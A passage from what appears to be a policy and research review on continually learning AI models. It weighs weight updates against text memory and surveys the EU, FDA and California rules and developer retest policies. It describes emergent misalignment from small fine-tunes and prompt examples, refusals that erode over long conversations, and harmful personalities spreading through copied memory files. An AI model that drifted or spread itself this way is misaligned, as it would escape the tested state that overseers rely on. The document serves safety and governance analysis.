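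Finding that a feature has survived may also not be enough. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* took a direction linked to honesty from an aligned model and added it to the misaligned copy trained on financial advice. The copy's score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, above the aligned model's 56.3%. The direction still worked in the misaligned copy, even though the copy behaved worse than the aligned model. An operator who checked only that the direction was intact would have missed the problem, so the check would also have to measure how strongly the model uses the direction on ordinary prompts.

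### Learning in text instead of weights

A system can also learn by writing notes to itself instead of changing its weights. The Aether essay argues that most risks of continual learning are much worse if the updates are unreadable and can take the model arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. People and automated monitors can read and filter notes, and deleting all of them returns the system to its tested state.

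The order of training also matters, according to the essay. Until now, safety training has usually come near the end, so it could correct what earlier training had done. If a model keeps learning after release, its last training comes from users' tasks, which nobody has chosen with safety in mind. The essay suggests giving a model that learns in its weights a little extra training in good character before each redeployment. If what the model learns is stored as text instead, the developer can leave the weights, and the safety training in them, unchanged.

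A model updated through text instead of weight changes can still become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which examples in the prompt alone caused emergent misalignment, at rates of 2–17% for medical and security topics, but not for insecure code. Models can also stop refusing requests over a long conversation that they would have refused at the start. Text still has the advantage that the operator can remove it.

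The Aether essay raises another drawback. If everything a system has learned is in a few files, the system or someone else can copy them easily, and a harmful personality could spread without anyone stealing the weights. The essay still describes unreadable memories shared by many copies as the greater concern.

The main objection is that text may not be enough. Steven Byrnes, quoted in the essay, argues that a system can't invent whole new fields of knowledge using only its context window, because models handle large amounts of unfamiliar, interconnected material badly. He also doubts that language models could do this by updating their weights. The essay suggests that text may be enough for most office work, but that research in mathematics or medicine may need changes to the weights. It predicts that companies will keep the systems that learn most freely in-house and release tested snapshots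 of them.

For now, an operator who wants a model to remember a customer's preferences should probably store them as text. An operator who wants the model to write better code, as Cursor does, has a stronger reason to change the weights. If competitors get much better results from weight updates, using text will become harder to justify commercially, even though it is safer.

### Rules for high-risk systems and medical devices

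Two sets of rules already let a company declare changes in advance. The EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before release and repeat it after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. After a delay agreed in 2026, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

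The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

Usama and Qadir point out that both arrangements depend on evidence that an update changed only what the company had declared. They know of no earlier method that provides this evidence for language models. A declared change envelope with a leakage certificate could supply part of it. The company would still need other tests for changes inside the envelope and for open-ended chat.

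### Rules for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the legal question is often whether a change creates a new model or makes another company responsible. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. Successive small updates by the original provider therefore don't create new models, but the provider's duties continue throughout.

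A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Small edits use far less, but frequent training could exceed the threshold if regulators added the updates together. If each update used 1% of the original computing power, 34 updates would exceed it, which is about a week of releases at one every five hours.

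California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Large developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each large developer must also explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The law sets no numerical threshold, so two companies could treat the same series of updates differently.

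In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that thresholds like these are poorly suited to models that keep changing. The computing power used in the original training roughly indicates what a model could do at release, but gives little information about what it has learned since. Regulating companies instead of models helps only partly if the important changes happen after the model has left the company's control. He adds that closer monitoring of each user's copy would raise privacy concerns.

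Emergent misalignment is another reason to doubt computing power as a trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein's harmful updates used 5,400 examples and about 40 training steps, a tiny fraction of the original training. A rule that exempts small updates would miss these. Testing behaviour after each update would be more likely to detect them, but it costs more and is harder to write into law.

### When developers' own policies call for new tests

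Developers face the same choice in their safety frameworks between counting each update separately and adding them up. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, did some of both. It called for a new comprehensive assessment either when a model became notably more capable, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

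A single five-hour update would almost never have met the first condition, but a long series would eventually have met the second. Six months is a long time at that rate, enough for about 880 releases. The conditions also concerned dangerous capabilities, so an update that weakened refusals without changing capabilities would not have triggered a new assessment by itself.

A better policy would require retesting a frequently updated model after a set time, when its total drift from the last fully evaluated version exceeds a limit, or immediately if its refusal rate or another safety score falls.

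### Who is responsible for the result

Wilf-Townsend gives an example of how learning during use complicates liability. A developer builds a model that doesn't discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses it for months, which gradually teaches it to discriminate, although nobody intended this. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have detected it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model.

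Responsibility is clearer when a company like Cursor approves every checkpoint, because the company chooses the reward, runs the tests and decides what to release. If each customer's copy learns by itself, the software company in Wilf-Townsend's example may be best placed to test for discrimination, since it knows the industry's rules and can compare many customers' copies. It would need access to those copies and would have to keep a record of what each had learned.
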